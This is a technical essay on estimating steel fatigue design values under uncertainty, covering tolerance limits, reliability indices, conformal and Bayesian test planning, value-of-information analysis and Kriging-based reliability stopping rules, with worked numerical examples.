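A conventional designer usually starts from tests on the steel itself. Meeker and colleagues note that designers need the lower tail of the strength distribution rather than its middle. A characteristic value is a low percentile of strength, often the fifth, which one specimen in twenty falls below. If strengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 900 MPa and a standard deviation of 40 MPa, the fifth percentile is 900 − 1.645 × 40, or 834 MPa.

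In practice a laboratory knows the mean and standard deviation only from a sample. A tolerance limit allows for this with a larger multiplier:

tolerance limit = sample mean − k × sample standard deviation

Statisticians choose k so that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of all specimens is stronger than the limit. Aerospace engineers use two such limits, both with 95% confidence. At least 90% of specimens exceed the B-basis value, and at least 99% exceed the A-basis value. The table shows both values for samples that all have a mean of 900 MPa and a standard deviation of 40 MPa.

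| Specimens tested | B-basis (MPa) | A-basis (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 764 | 670 |
| 10 | 806 | 741 |
| 30 | 829 | 777 |
| 100 | 839 | 793 |
| Distribution known exactly | 849 | 807 |

With five specimens, a designer has to give up 137 MPa of the A-basis value simply because the sample is small.

These values assume a bell curve. Without that assumption, the strength of the weakest of 29 specimens can serve as the B-basis value. The chance that all 29 come from the strongest 90% of the population is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so with at least 95% confidence the weakest one lies below the strength that 90% of the population exceeds. By the same argument, the A-basis value requires 299 specimens.

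Fatigue strength is harder to handle than this, because nobody measures it directly and some specimens are runouts. Meeker and colleagues report that international and American standards, and the aerospace handbook of metal properties, still recommend statistical methods from the late 1940s to the late 1960s. The conventional design value is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a model.

The tolerance limit describes specimens of a steel that a laboratory has tested, while a prediction interval describes a steel that may not exist yet. If errors are symmetric, about 5% of steels fall below the lower end of a 90% interval. That share is an average over all steels, but a designer needs the figure for one particular steel.

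### The reliability index

A designer also has to consider the load. The reliability index divides the average safety margin by its standard deviation:

index = (mean strength − mean load) / √(strength variance + load variance)

If both follow bell curves and are independent, the failure probability is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below minus the index.

In this example, a steel has a predicted strength of 900 MPa, and the highest cyclic stress in the part averages 750 MPa with a standard deviation of 30 MPa. The stress values are invented, but the errors in predicted strength come from Boruah's comparison of prediction intervals.

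| Steels used to estimate the error | Standard deviation (MPa) | Index | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weaker quarters | 15.7 | 4.4 | 5 |
| All four quarters combined | 24.6 | 3.9 | 54 |
| Strongest quarter | 40.9 | 3.0 | 1,550 |

A steel with a predicted strength of 900 MPa belongs to the strongest quarter, so the bottom row applies. The failure probability there is about 1.5 in a thousand, more than 300 times that in the top row, although the error is only 2.6 times as large. An engineer who used the error for all steels combined would underestimate this probability by a factor of almost 30. To restore an index of 4.4, the designer would have to reduce the average load from 750 to about 675 MPa.

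This probability of 1.5 in a thousand is an average over many designs, most of them safe and a few very unsafe. It is not the fraction of parts that will break in any one design, because all parts made from the same steel share the same prediction error. If the steel's true strength is 900 MPa, the margin is five times the standard deviation of the load and almost no part fails. If it is 800 MPa, about 5% of the parts fail. Testing the chosen steel would help to show whether a design is one of the unsafe ones.

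The calculation also leaves out the scatter between specimens. The errors are differences between predicted and fitted strengths, and about half the specimens fail at the fitted strength. If individual parts scatter around that strength with a standard deviation of 30 MPa, the probability rises from 5 to about 460 in a million in the top row, and from 1,550 to about 5,500 in a million in the bottom row.

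### Why a 90% interval cannot establish a small probability

Checking that 90% intervals cover 90% of the test steels provides little evidence for the figure of 5 in a million, because that figure depends on errors far larger than those at the ends of a 90% interval.

Suppose 99% of predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 15.7 MPa, and the other 1% have errors with a standard deviation of 80 MPa. An interval of ±26 MPa then covers 89.4% of errors, compared with 90% if all errors were of the first kind. It would take thousands of test steels to detect this difference. But the failure probability in the example rises from 5 to about 400 in a million, because nearly all failures come from the less accurate 1% of predictions. This is a realistic concern, since the errors of the FUELS random forest had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

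Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the tails, but it needs a great deal of data to say anything about them. Its rule for the position, (1 − α)(n + 1), gives a finite interval only if the result is no greater than n, the number of calibration steels. The permitted miss rate α must therefore satisfy

α ≥ 1/(n + 1)

| Permitted miss rate | Calibration steels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
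| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 5 in 1,000,000 | 199,999 |

Boruah's 87 calibration steels can support a miss rate of 1.1% at best, and the 22 or so in the strongest group 4.3%. Using the entire NIMS dataset for calibration would lower the limit to 0.23% but leave no steels for training. These limits apply to the miss rate averaged over possible calibration sets. To be 95% confident of a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, as with a tolerance limit, an engineer would need 2,995 calibration steels.

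The problem remains even when there is a large gap between strength and load. For any stress between the two, say 820 MPa, a part can fail only if its strength is below that stress or its load is above it, so the failure probability is at most the sum of those two probabilities. Good load data might make the second probability tiny. But with 87 calibration steels, no conformal guarantee can bring the first below 1.1%, so this bound on the failure probability cannot be lower than 1.1% either.

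Claims of a few failures per million therefore always rest on an assumed shape for the tail of the distribution, whether the strength comes from a machine-learning model or from tests on ten specimens. Engineers have long experience with this assumption for tested specimens but much less with the errors of a new model, and retraining the model can change those errors.

### Whether safety factors already cover model error

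Many engineers would reply that the large safety factors already used in design leave plenty of room for the errors of a good model. The wing example supports them, since the model's error barely changed the scatter factor. Conventional methods also have errors. The FKM guideline had large errors on the Bosch database, yet engineers design safe parts with it. EASA likewise says that uncertainty in safety-critical applications is not unique to machine learning and calls for the same conservative approach as before.

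But the guideline is deliberately conservative. It overestimates a steel's strength by more than 50 MPa in about 5% of cases, given the average underestimate of 60 MPa and the spread of 67 MPa assumed earlier. A model with no bias and a spread of 40.9 MPa does so in 11% of cases. The model is much more accurate, yet an engineer who switched to it and kept the same safety factor would make large unsafe errors about twice as often, because the guideline's tendency to underestimate strength was part of the safety margin.

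A designer can restore this caution by using a low percentile of the prediction instead of its mean. Ladrón and colleagues suggest building it into the training by penalizing overestimates of life more heavily than underestimates. Their present training penalizes both equally. They also expected it to favour accuracy where damage is high, but they trained the networks on the logarithm of the damage, so a 10% error counts the same at any level. Errors still tended to be smaller at high damage, but the training method does not guarantee this.

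A single safety factor also gives unequal protection when the uncertainty varies. In the example with a strength of 900 MPa and a load of 750 MPa, the factor is 1.2 in every row of the table, but the failure probability ranges from 5 to 1,550 in a million. To keep the risk the same, the factor would have to increase with the uncertainty.

The engineers' reply is hardest to defend when the model extrapolates. A factor of 1.2 on a predicted 900 MPa protects against an overestimate of up to 150 MPa, if the applied stress is exactly 750 MPa. Errors on familiar steels rarely get that large, but in Segal and colleagues' test of yield strength predictions, the average error for the strongest steels was several times as large. Engineers can therefore rely on existing factors only if someone has measured the model's errors on steels like the new one and found them small compared with the uncertainties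 the factor was meant to cover. That condition is met for the wing on familiar missions, but nobody has shown that it is met for a new family of steels.

### From a laboratory specimen to a part in service

Even a perfect prediction of the NIMS fatigue strength would apply only to a small, smooth bar in dry air, and a real part can be much weaker.

If a notch doubles the local stress and has its full effect, a steel with a strength of 900 MPa can carry a nominal stress of only 450 MPa. The effect is often smaller in soft steels, but very strong steels tend to be sensitive to notches. The wing model includes the stress concentration factor as an input, but the NIMS models have no comparable input.

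A larger part has more places where a crack can start. If an 8 mm bar has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous inclusion in its highly stressed region, a part with 50 times as much highly stressed metal has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An inclusion that is a rare outlier in the laboratory would then be common in service.

Salt water and other corrosive environments can pit the surface and help cracks start and grow. Steel that would survive indefinitely in dry air may then have no safe stress. The effect depends on time as well as the number of cycles, so a quick test can miss it.

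The NIMS fatigue strengths are for ten million cycles. A shaft turning 3,000 times a minute reaches that number in 56 hours, and a car wheel reaches it in about 20,000 kilometres. High-strength steels can still crack from the inside much later, so surviving ten million cycles is weak evidence that a part will survive a billion.

The laboratory interval does not include any of these effects, because the calibration specimens were not subject to them. They can easily affect the failure probability more than the model's error does. If size and surface condition reduce the strength in the example by 10%, to 810 MPa, the index falls from 3.0 to 1.2 and the failure probability rises from 0.15% to about 12%.

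Designers multiply the laboratory strength by correction factors for such effects, which are uncertain too. Suppose the factors together reduce the strength to 60% of the laboratory value, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The predicted 900 MPa, with an error of 40.9 MPa, becomes 540 MPa with a standard deviation of about 59 MPa. If the model made no errors, the standard deviation would still be 54 MPa.

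## Deciding whether to run more fatigue tests

An engineer whose model predicts a fatigue strength of 900 MPa with a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa can accept a low design value, switch to another steel or collect more data. The engineer can add other steels to the model's training set or test the steel that will go into the part. These remove different errors, and neither is worth paying for if the result would not change the design.

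### More steels, or more tests of one steel

Suppose unrecorded features such as inclusion size contribute 30 MPa of the 40.9 MPa standard deviation, and the shortage of strong steels in the training data contributes the other 27.8 MPa (the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total). Adding more steels to the training data can remove only the second part, so the standard deviation would never fall below 30 MPa.

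Tests of the chosen steel can leave less uncertainty than the model's prediction, because the results already include the weakening effect of the steel's inclusions, even if no one has measured them. The engineer can find out that the steel is 40 MPa weaker than predicted without knowing why.

Such tests help only with that steel, and perhaps only with the heat that supplied the specimens. A company that will buy from many heats has to take specimens from several of them. Adding new steels to the training data, by contrast, improves every later prediction for similar steels, so it may suit a company with twenty designs ahead of it better than one with a single axle to finish. Selection rules such as the one in FUELS don't settle this choice, because they are designed to find a stronger steel.

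### The staircase method

Weichert, Kister and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in Fatigue Strength Estimation*, estimate that one fatigue experiment costs about $10,000 and takes about two months. They do not break down either figure. A bar turning 50 times a second, as in the NIMS tests, reaches ten million cycles in 2.3 days, so the two months must reflect preparation, waiting, a slower machine or a much longer test. A laboratory with cheaper tests should run more of them than the examples below suggest.

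For that money, the laboratory learns only whether one specimen broke or survived at one load. The German standard for fatigue testing prescribes the staircase method for choosing the loads. The engineer picks a starting load and a step size. If a specimen breaks, the next one is tested one step lower, and if it survives, one step higher. The loads soon move up and down around the level at which half the specimens break. A series is valid only if it returns to the starting load at least once, covers at least three loads and changes direction at least twice.

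Each step multiplies or divides the load by a fixed factor d. In an invented series with a factor of 1.07 and a starting load of 400 newtons (N), the results are:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (N) | 400 | 429 | 400 | 373 | 400 | 373 | 400 |
| Result | runout | break | break | runout | break | runout | break |

To estimate the strength, the engineer counts how many steps each test lay above the lowest load and takes the average, here 6/7. The estimate is the lowest load raised by that many steps:

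strength = lowest load × d^(average number of steps)

This gives 396 N, but Weichert and colleagues print the formula without d, as the lowest load times the average number of steps. That version would give 320 N, which is below every load in the series, so it must be a misprint.

Both settings can waste specimens. If the steps are too large, the series may never cover three loads, and if they are too small, the series takes many tests to change direction twice. A bad starting load is worse. With steps of about 7%, a series that starts at 100 N needs 20 steps to reach a true strength of 400 N. At one specimen per step, those tests cost $200,000 and take more than three years before the useful tests begin. A start at 700 N is also 300 N off but needs only eight steps, because each step is larger in newtons when the load is high.

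### Using a prediction as the starting belief

The staircase method treats every steel as if nobody had tested a similar one. Weichert and colleagues start instead from a Gaussian process trained on 114 stainless steels. It has four inputs:

- the volume of highly loaded metal in the specimen
- the hardness at its edge
- the type of loading
- the ratio of the lowest to the highest load in a cycle

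The model's R² was 0.91 on a held-out fifth of the data. For a new steel, the model's predicted mean and standard deviation are the starting belief, or prior.

Each test then updates the belief. Weichert and colleagues assume that the logarithms of the specimens' strengths follow a bell curve, as the German standard does. If half the specimens break at load m, the chance of a break at load l is

P(break) = Φ((log l − log m) / s)

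where s is the scatter between specimens and Φ is the bell-curve share from the FUELS formula. The method multiplies the starting probability of each possible m by the probability of the result that the laboratory observed, then rescales so that the total is 100%.

A belief with only three possible values is enough to follow the arithmetic. The scatter is again about 7%.

| Load at which half the specimens break | Starting belief | After a break at 400 N | After a further runout at 370 N |
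|---|---|---|---|
| 370 N | 33% | 57% | 43% |
| 400 N | 33% | 33% | 43% |
| 430 N | 33% | 10% | 14% |

The break makes the lowest strength value the most probable, and the runout partly reverses this. Every test is valid, which is not always true in a staircase series. The engineer can read off an estimate and its uncertainty after each specimen.

The belief also determines the next load, through one of two rules. For each candidate load, the first rule averages the spread the belief would have after a break and after a runout, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the load with the lowest average. It measures spread by entropy, which is high when many values remain plausible. In the example, a break at 300 N would be very informative, but even the weakest steel has only a 1 in 800 chance of breaking there, so the test would almost certainly confirm what the engineer already believes.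 The most informative load is usually one where the result is hard to predict. The second rule is a shortcut that always picks the current best estimate, where a break and a runout are about equally likely.

Magazzeni, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimised Collection Strategies for Fatigue Strength Testing*, had already combined this kind of updating with staircase tests and reported more efficient estimates. Weichert and colleagues object that this method still uses load levels fixed in advance, so poorly chosen levels can waste specimens. For life tests at high stress, *Sequential Bayesian Design for Accelerated Life Tests* (2018) found in simulations that choosing each test based on earlier results was more robust and efficient than fixing the whole plan at the start.

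### Simulations with wrong starting beliefs

To see what happens when the prediction is wrong, Weichert and colleagues simulated tests of a material with a true strength of 400 N. The starting belief was centred on the true value, 75% below it or 75% above it, and was very narrow, moderate or extremely wide. They ran each method 100 times, with 30 tests per run. The staircase method started at the centre of the belief.

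When the starting belief was centred on the true strength, both Bayesian rules came close to that strength quickly, and after ten tests the width of the belief hardly mattered. The staircase method settled about 10 N away from the true strength, probably because its fixed steps were too coarse to get closer. When the starting belief was wide and centred on the wrong value, the Bayesian rules recovered faster than the staircase. Rounding the recommended loads to multiples of ten, as laboratories commonly do, made no noticeable difference to any method.

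The Bayesian rules could fail when the starting belief was both wrong and very narrow. Neither rule found the true strength when the belief was too high, and only the entropy rule recovered when it was too low. It is unclear how extreme this case was, because the paper gives the narrow width as 10^0.1 N, or about 1.3 N, but it also prints the scatter in newtons and then uses it as a factor, so the width may be a factor too.

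The software calculates the remaining uncertainty using only strengths within two standard deviations of the Gaussian process's prediction, and the entropy rule draws its points from the same range. This makes overly narrow predictions more dangerous than they need to be. If the predicted standard deviations are right, about 5% of materials lie outside the range. If they are half as large as they should be, 32% do. For those materials, no number of tests can make the stated uncertainty include the true strength. Weichert and colleagues chose the range because the predicted distribution is usually much wider than the distribution after testing, but this doesn't help when the true strength is outside the range.

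They recommend replacing a questionable prediction with a wide belief, for example for cast iron or for a stainless steel whose heat treatment is not in the training data. An engineer has to recognise these cases without the model's help. None of the four inputs identifies the alloy, so the model gives a cast-iron specimen the same narrow belief as a stainless specimen of the same size, hardness and loading that resembles the training data.

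The simulations also favored the method because the simulated specimens followed the bell curve that the analysis assumes, and Weichert and colleagues did not vary the scatter. If real specimens scatter more than the engineer assumes, the analysis will give each result too much weight. A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Inference for Fatigue Strength Estimation* (Weichert, Haedecke and colleagues, 2025), reports that the approach needs fewer experiments than standard procedures to produce an equally precise estimate.

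### The cost of an overconfident belief

A less extreme case can be worked out by hand. A model predicts a strength of 400 MPa, the true value is 340 MPa, and the laboratory's tests average 340 MPa with a standard error of 10 MPa. If the belief and the test error both follow bell curves, the combined estimate is an average weighted by precision,

estimate = (belief/b² + test result/e²) / (1/b² + 1/e²)

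where b is the stated uncertainty of the belief and e the standard error of the tests.

| Stated uncertainty of the belief (MPa) | Estimate after the tests (MPa) | New standard deviation (MPa) | Strength exceeded with 95% probability (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 370 | 7.1 | 358 |
| 60 | 342 | 9.9 | 325 |

Both rows use the same prediction and tests. With a stated uncertainty of 10 MPa, the model's prediction gets as much weight as the whole test series, so the estimate is halfway between them. The updated standard deviation is also smaller than in the other row, which makes the worse estimate look more precise. Even its cautious lower value of 358 MPa is 18 MPa above the true strength.

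Further testing corrects the error slowly. A break-or-runout test is less informative than a direct measurement of strength, and even with every load close to the median the number of tests needed is about

n = 1.57 × (scatter / standard error)²

With a scatter of 30 MPa between specimens, the laboratory needs about 14 tests to reach the standard error of 10 MPa. It would need eleven such series, or more than 150 tests, to bring the overconfident estimate within 5 MPa of the true fatigue strength. With the realistic uncertainty of 60 MPa, the first series is enough.

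The engineer could have caught the problem by checking, before combining the two numbers, whether they differed by more than their uncertainties would explain. If the belief and the tests each have an uncertainty of 10 MPa, they should typically differ by √(10² + 10²), or about 14 MPa. A difference of 60 MPa is 4.2 times that and would occur by chance about once in 45,000 cases, so the stated uncertainty of the belief is almost certainly wrong. If the belief had a stated uncertainty of 60 MPa, the same difference would be unremarkable.

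Overstating the model's uncertainty does less damage than understating it. If the model is accurate to 10 MPa but its stated uncertainty is 60 MPa, the engineer mostly ignores a good prediction and needs about twice as many tests for the same precision. The extra tests cost money, but the estimate stays close to the truth.

### When a test is worth its price

The entropy rule picks an informative load, but it does not consider whether the information is worth $10,000. Value-of-information analysis does. It compares the best decision available now with the decisions the engineer would make after each possible test result:

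value of the tests = expected outcome when deciding after the tests − expected outcome of the best decision now

The tests are worth running if this value exceeds their cost. The value is never negative, since the engineer can always ignore the results, and it is zero if no result would change the decision.

The steel with a predicted strength of 900 MPa and a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa has a fifth percentile, or 5% lower bound, of about 833 MPa. If tests reduce the standard deviation to 15 MPa, the estimate will move up or down, but on average it stays at 900 MPa, so the expected lower bound is about 875 MPa.

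The increase of 42 MPa is an average. The new estimate will vary around 900 MPa with a standard deviation of √(40.9² − 15²), or 38 MPa. In about one case in eight, the bound will be lower after the tests than before. Whether the tests can change the design depends on the bound the part requires.

| Required lower bound (MPa) | Without tests | Chance of meeting it after tests |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Met | 98% |
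| 860 | Not met | 66% |
| 950 | Not met | 2% |

At 860 MPa, the tests will probably lead the engineer to accept a steel that would otherwise be rejected. At 950 MPa they almost certainly won't, and the engineer should look for a stronger steel or make the part thicker. At 800 MPa the steel already qualifies, and the only reason to test is the 2% chance that the results will disqualify it. An entropy rule would give the same test loads in all three cases.

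Suppose using the steel saves $300,000 if its strength is at least 850 MPa, but causes a $3 million loss through recalls and repairs if it is weaker. With a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa, the chance that it is too weak is 11%, and using it has an expected loss of $66,000. Without tests, the engineer should therefore reject the steel and gain nothing.

With a scatter of 30 MPa between specimens, it takes six tests to reduce the standard deviation to 15 MPa. Using the steel then makes sense if the new estimate is at least 870 MPa, which has a 78% chance of happening. Allowing for the few cases in which the steel is still too weak, the expected gain is about $217,000. The tests cost $60,000, so they are well worth running if the project can wait a year.

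Whether more tests are worth running depends heavily on the scatter. Weichert and colleagues simulated a scatter of about 7%, which is 62 MPa for this steel. With that much scatter, reaching the same precision would take 24 tests and cost $240,000, which is more than the tests are worth.

Error bars that are too narrow can reverse the decision. If the engineer uses an error bar of 15.7 MPa, the figure for the weakest three quarters of the NIMS steels, the steel seems to have only a 0.07% chance of being too weak. Knowing its strength exactly would then seem to be worth about $2,200, less than a quarter of the price of one test. The engineer would use the steel without testing it and expect to gain $298,000, when the true expectation is a loss of $66,000. The calculation assumes the stated uncertainty is correct, so if the model is overconfident, the tests that would reveal this seem too expensive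 to be worth running.

Error bars that are too wide can lead to unnecessary tests. For a steel from the weaker quarters with the same 50 MPa margin, using the average error bar of 24.6 MPa puts the value of knowing its fatigue strength exactly at $63,000, nearly thirty times the true figure.

The choice of test specimen also matters. In the earlier design example, the estimated strength of the finished part had a standard deviation of 59 MPa after correction for size, surface and notches. Six tests on smooth bars would reduce this only to about 55 MPa, because most of the uncertainty comes from the correction factors. Testing specimens with the part's own notch and surface finish would probably be a better use of the same money.

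### A stopping rule from reliability analysis

Engineers who calculate failure probabilities by computer have a similar problem. Each simulation of a structure can take hours, and a plain Monte Carlo estimate, which tries random combinations of loads, dimensions and material properties and counts the failures, may need a million of them. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, introduced a widely copied shortcut that replaces most of the simulations with a Gaussian process, which engineers in this field call Kriging. It works as follows:

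1. Draw a large random sample of design points, each a combination of loads, dimensions and material properties.
2. Simulate a small number of them and train a Gaussian process to predict the safety margin, which is negative if the structure fails.
3. For every point in the sample, calculate U = |predicted margin| / standard deviation.
4. If the smallest U is at least 2, stop, and report the share of points with a negative predicted margin as the failure probability.
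5. Otherwise, simulate the point with the smallest U, retrain the model and return to step 3.

U is a point's predicted distance from the failure boundary, measured in standard deviations. A point with a predicted margin of 60 MPa and a standard deviation of 40 MPa has a U of 1.5 and may be on the wrong side. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) explains that, if the error bars are right, a point with a U of 2 has a 2.3% probability of being on the wrong side. The rule doesn't need accurate margins far from the boundary, because only their sign matters there.

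On a standard test problem with four separate ways to fail, Echard and colleagues needed 126 simulations to get the same failure probability as a million simulations, 4.416 in 1,000, according to *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020). The result does not depend on a lucky start, since *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment* (2020) repeated the calculation 100 times and needed 128 simulations on average, with an average estimate within 1% of the reference.

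Other researchers thought the rule stopped too late. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021) call it extremely conservative in *Active learning for structural reliability*, a survey that benchmarks 39 strategies on 20 problems. In a sample of a million points with 4,416 failures, one misclassified point changes the estimate by only 0.02%, but the simulations continue even if only one point has a U of 1.9. Later methods therefore tolerate a few such points or use the failure probability itself to decide when to stop. One rule in the benchmark calculates the reliability index twice, once with two standard deviations added to every predicted margin and once with two subtracted. It stops when the two results differ by no more than 1% three times in a row. The variance-based method of 2020 needed 68 simulations on the four-part problem, about half as many as AK-MCS.

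### Stopping before finding every way to fail

Recent criticism concerns the opposite error, stopping too early. In *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, Yeh (2026) examined 1,660 runs of AK-MCS and related methods on problems with four failure modes, such as a part that can crack at any of four places. Yeh called a mode unlearned if its estimated probability was less than half or more than twice the known true probability. At least one mode was unlearned in 198 runs, and all 198 underestimated the total failure probability.

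Most of these runs used all their allotted simulations without meeting the stopping rule, so an engineer would at least know that something may be wrong. But 17 of them, including four AK-MCS runs, met the rule with failure probabilities 11 to 62% too low. In the worst case, a true probability of 4 in 1,000 would have appeared as 1.5 in 1,000. The 17 runs are only about 3.5% of the 487 that met the rule, but an engineer has no way to tell them from the others.

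Yeh used a different stopping rule from Echard and colleagues. Yeh's rule adds up the misclassification probabilities of all points, divides the sum by the number of predicted failures, and stops the run when this estimated error is at most 2% in two consecutive rounds. The results therefore do not measure how often the original rule fails. The original rule is stricter about individual points, so some of the 17 runs might have continued under it.

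Yeh's rule still has the same weakness as the original, because both take their error bars from the model they are checking. In one of Yeh's test problems, the largest failure mode accounts for 1,351 of the 4,454 failures in a million points. If the Gaussian process misses this mode and predicts that all 1,351 points are safe, each exactly two standard deviations from the boundary, the original rule accepts them. Each point has an estimated 2.3% chance of being misclassified, so the estimated error is 1,351 × 2.3% divided by 3,103 predicted failures, or 1.0%. Yeh's rule therefore accepts them too, although the real error is 30%. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) had already described this risk of stopping before finding one of the failure regions.

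The risk of missing a failure mode depends on how a method picks its simulations. AK-MCS picks them from a random sample, which covers every region where failures are at all common. Some newer methods instead search the whole space for the point that scores highest on a formula. One of these, a gradient search, missed a failure mode in 59 of 60 runs when it chose one point at a time.

Even with a single failure region, searching thoroughly for the highest-scoring point can make the estimated failure probability less accurate. Yeh tested a 23-bar truss with a budget of 200 simulations. One search method was very good at finding the highest-scoring point, but the points it chose clustered around the most probable combination of loads and properties that causes failure. The model remained wrong about the rest of the failure region, and the median estimate was only 31% of the true failure probability.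 AK-MCS spread its simulations more widely and had a median error of 1.1%. Yeh added this exploratory part of the study after seeing the main results.

The method can also miss very small failure probabilities. If the true probability is 5 in a million, a random sample of 100,000 points contains no failures in 61% of cases. The method can then correctly classify every point as safe, with a U above 2, and estimate a failure probability of zero. Moustapha and colleagues recommend sampling methods that move towards the failure region.

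Conformal intervals might fix unreliable error bars, but they assume exchangeable data, and choosing simulations adaptively breaks that assumption. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) adds these intervals to the method. On the four-part problem, their coverage fell moderately below the intended 90% while the method was concentrating simulations most heavily near the boundary, then recovered towards the end. An engineer who stopped during that phase would have relied on the intervals when they were least reliable.

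### Applying the rule to a steel

It is risky to skip fatigue tests whenever the predicted strength is at least two standard deviations from the cyclic stress, because the error bars may be too narrow. With a predicted strength of 900 MPa, a cyclic stress of 820 MPa and a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa, the distance U is 1.96 standard deviations, so the steel needs testing. With the average error bar of 24.6 MPa, U is 3.3, and an engineer following the rule would skip the tests. If all error bars are half as wide as they should be, a reported U of 2 should be 1, and the chance that the true strength is on the wrong side of the cyclic stress is 16% instead of 2.3%.

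Two differences limit the comparison. A simulation gives the same result every time, so one run is enough for each design point, whereas two specimens of the same steel can give different results. Also, a 2.3% chance of misclassification is tolerable for one point among a million but far too high for the only steel in a design.

Yeh recommends checking whether the chosen points cover all the failure modes, though the study does not test such a check on structures whose modes are unknown. The missing mode in the example contains 1,351 of a million points, so random spot checks would take about 740 simulations on average to hit it once, almost six times as many as AK-MCS needed in total. Using engineering knowledge would take fewer. Someone who knows that a shaft can crack at the keyway, at the shoulder or from an inclusion below the surface can put at least one of the first simulations, or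 the first specimens, in each of those places.
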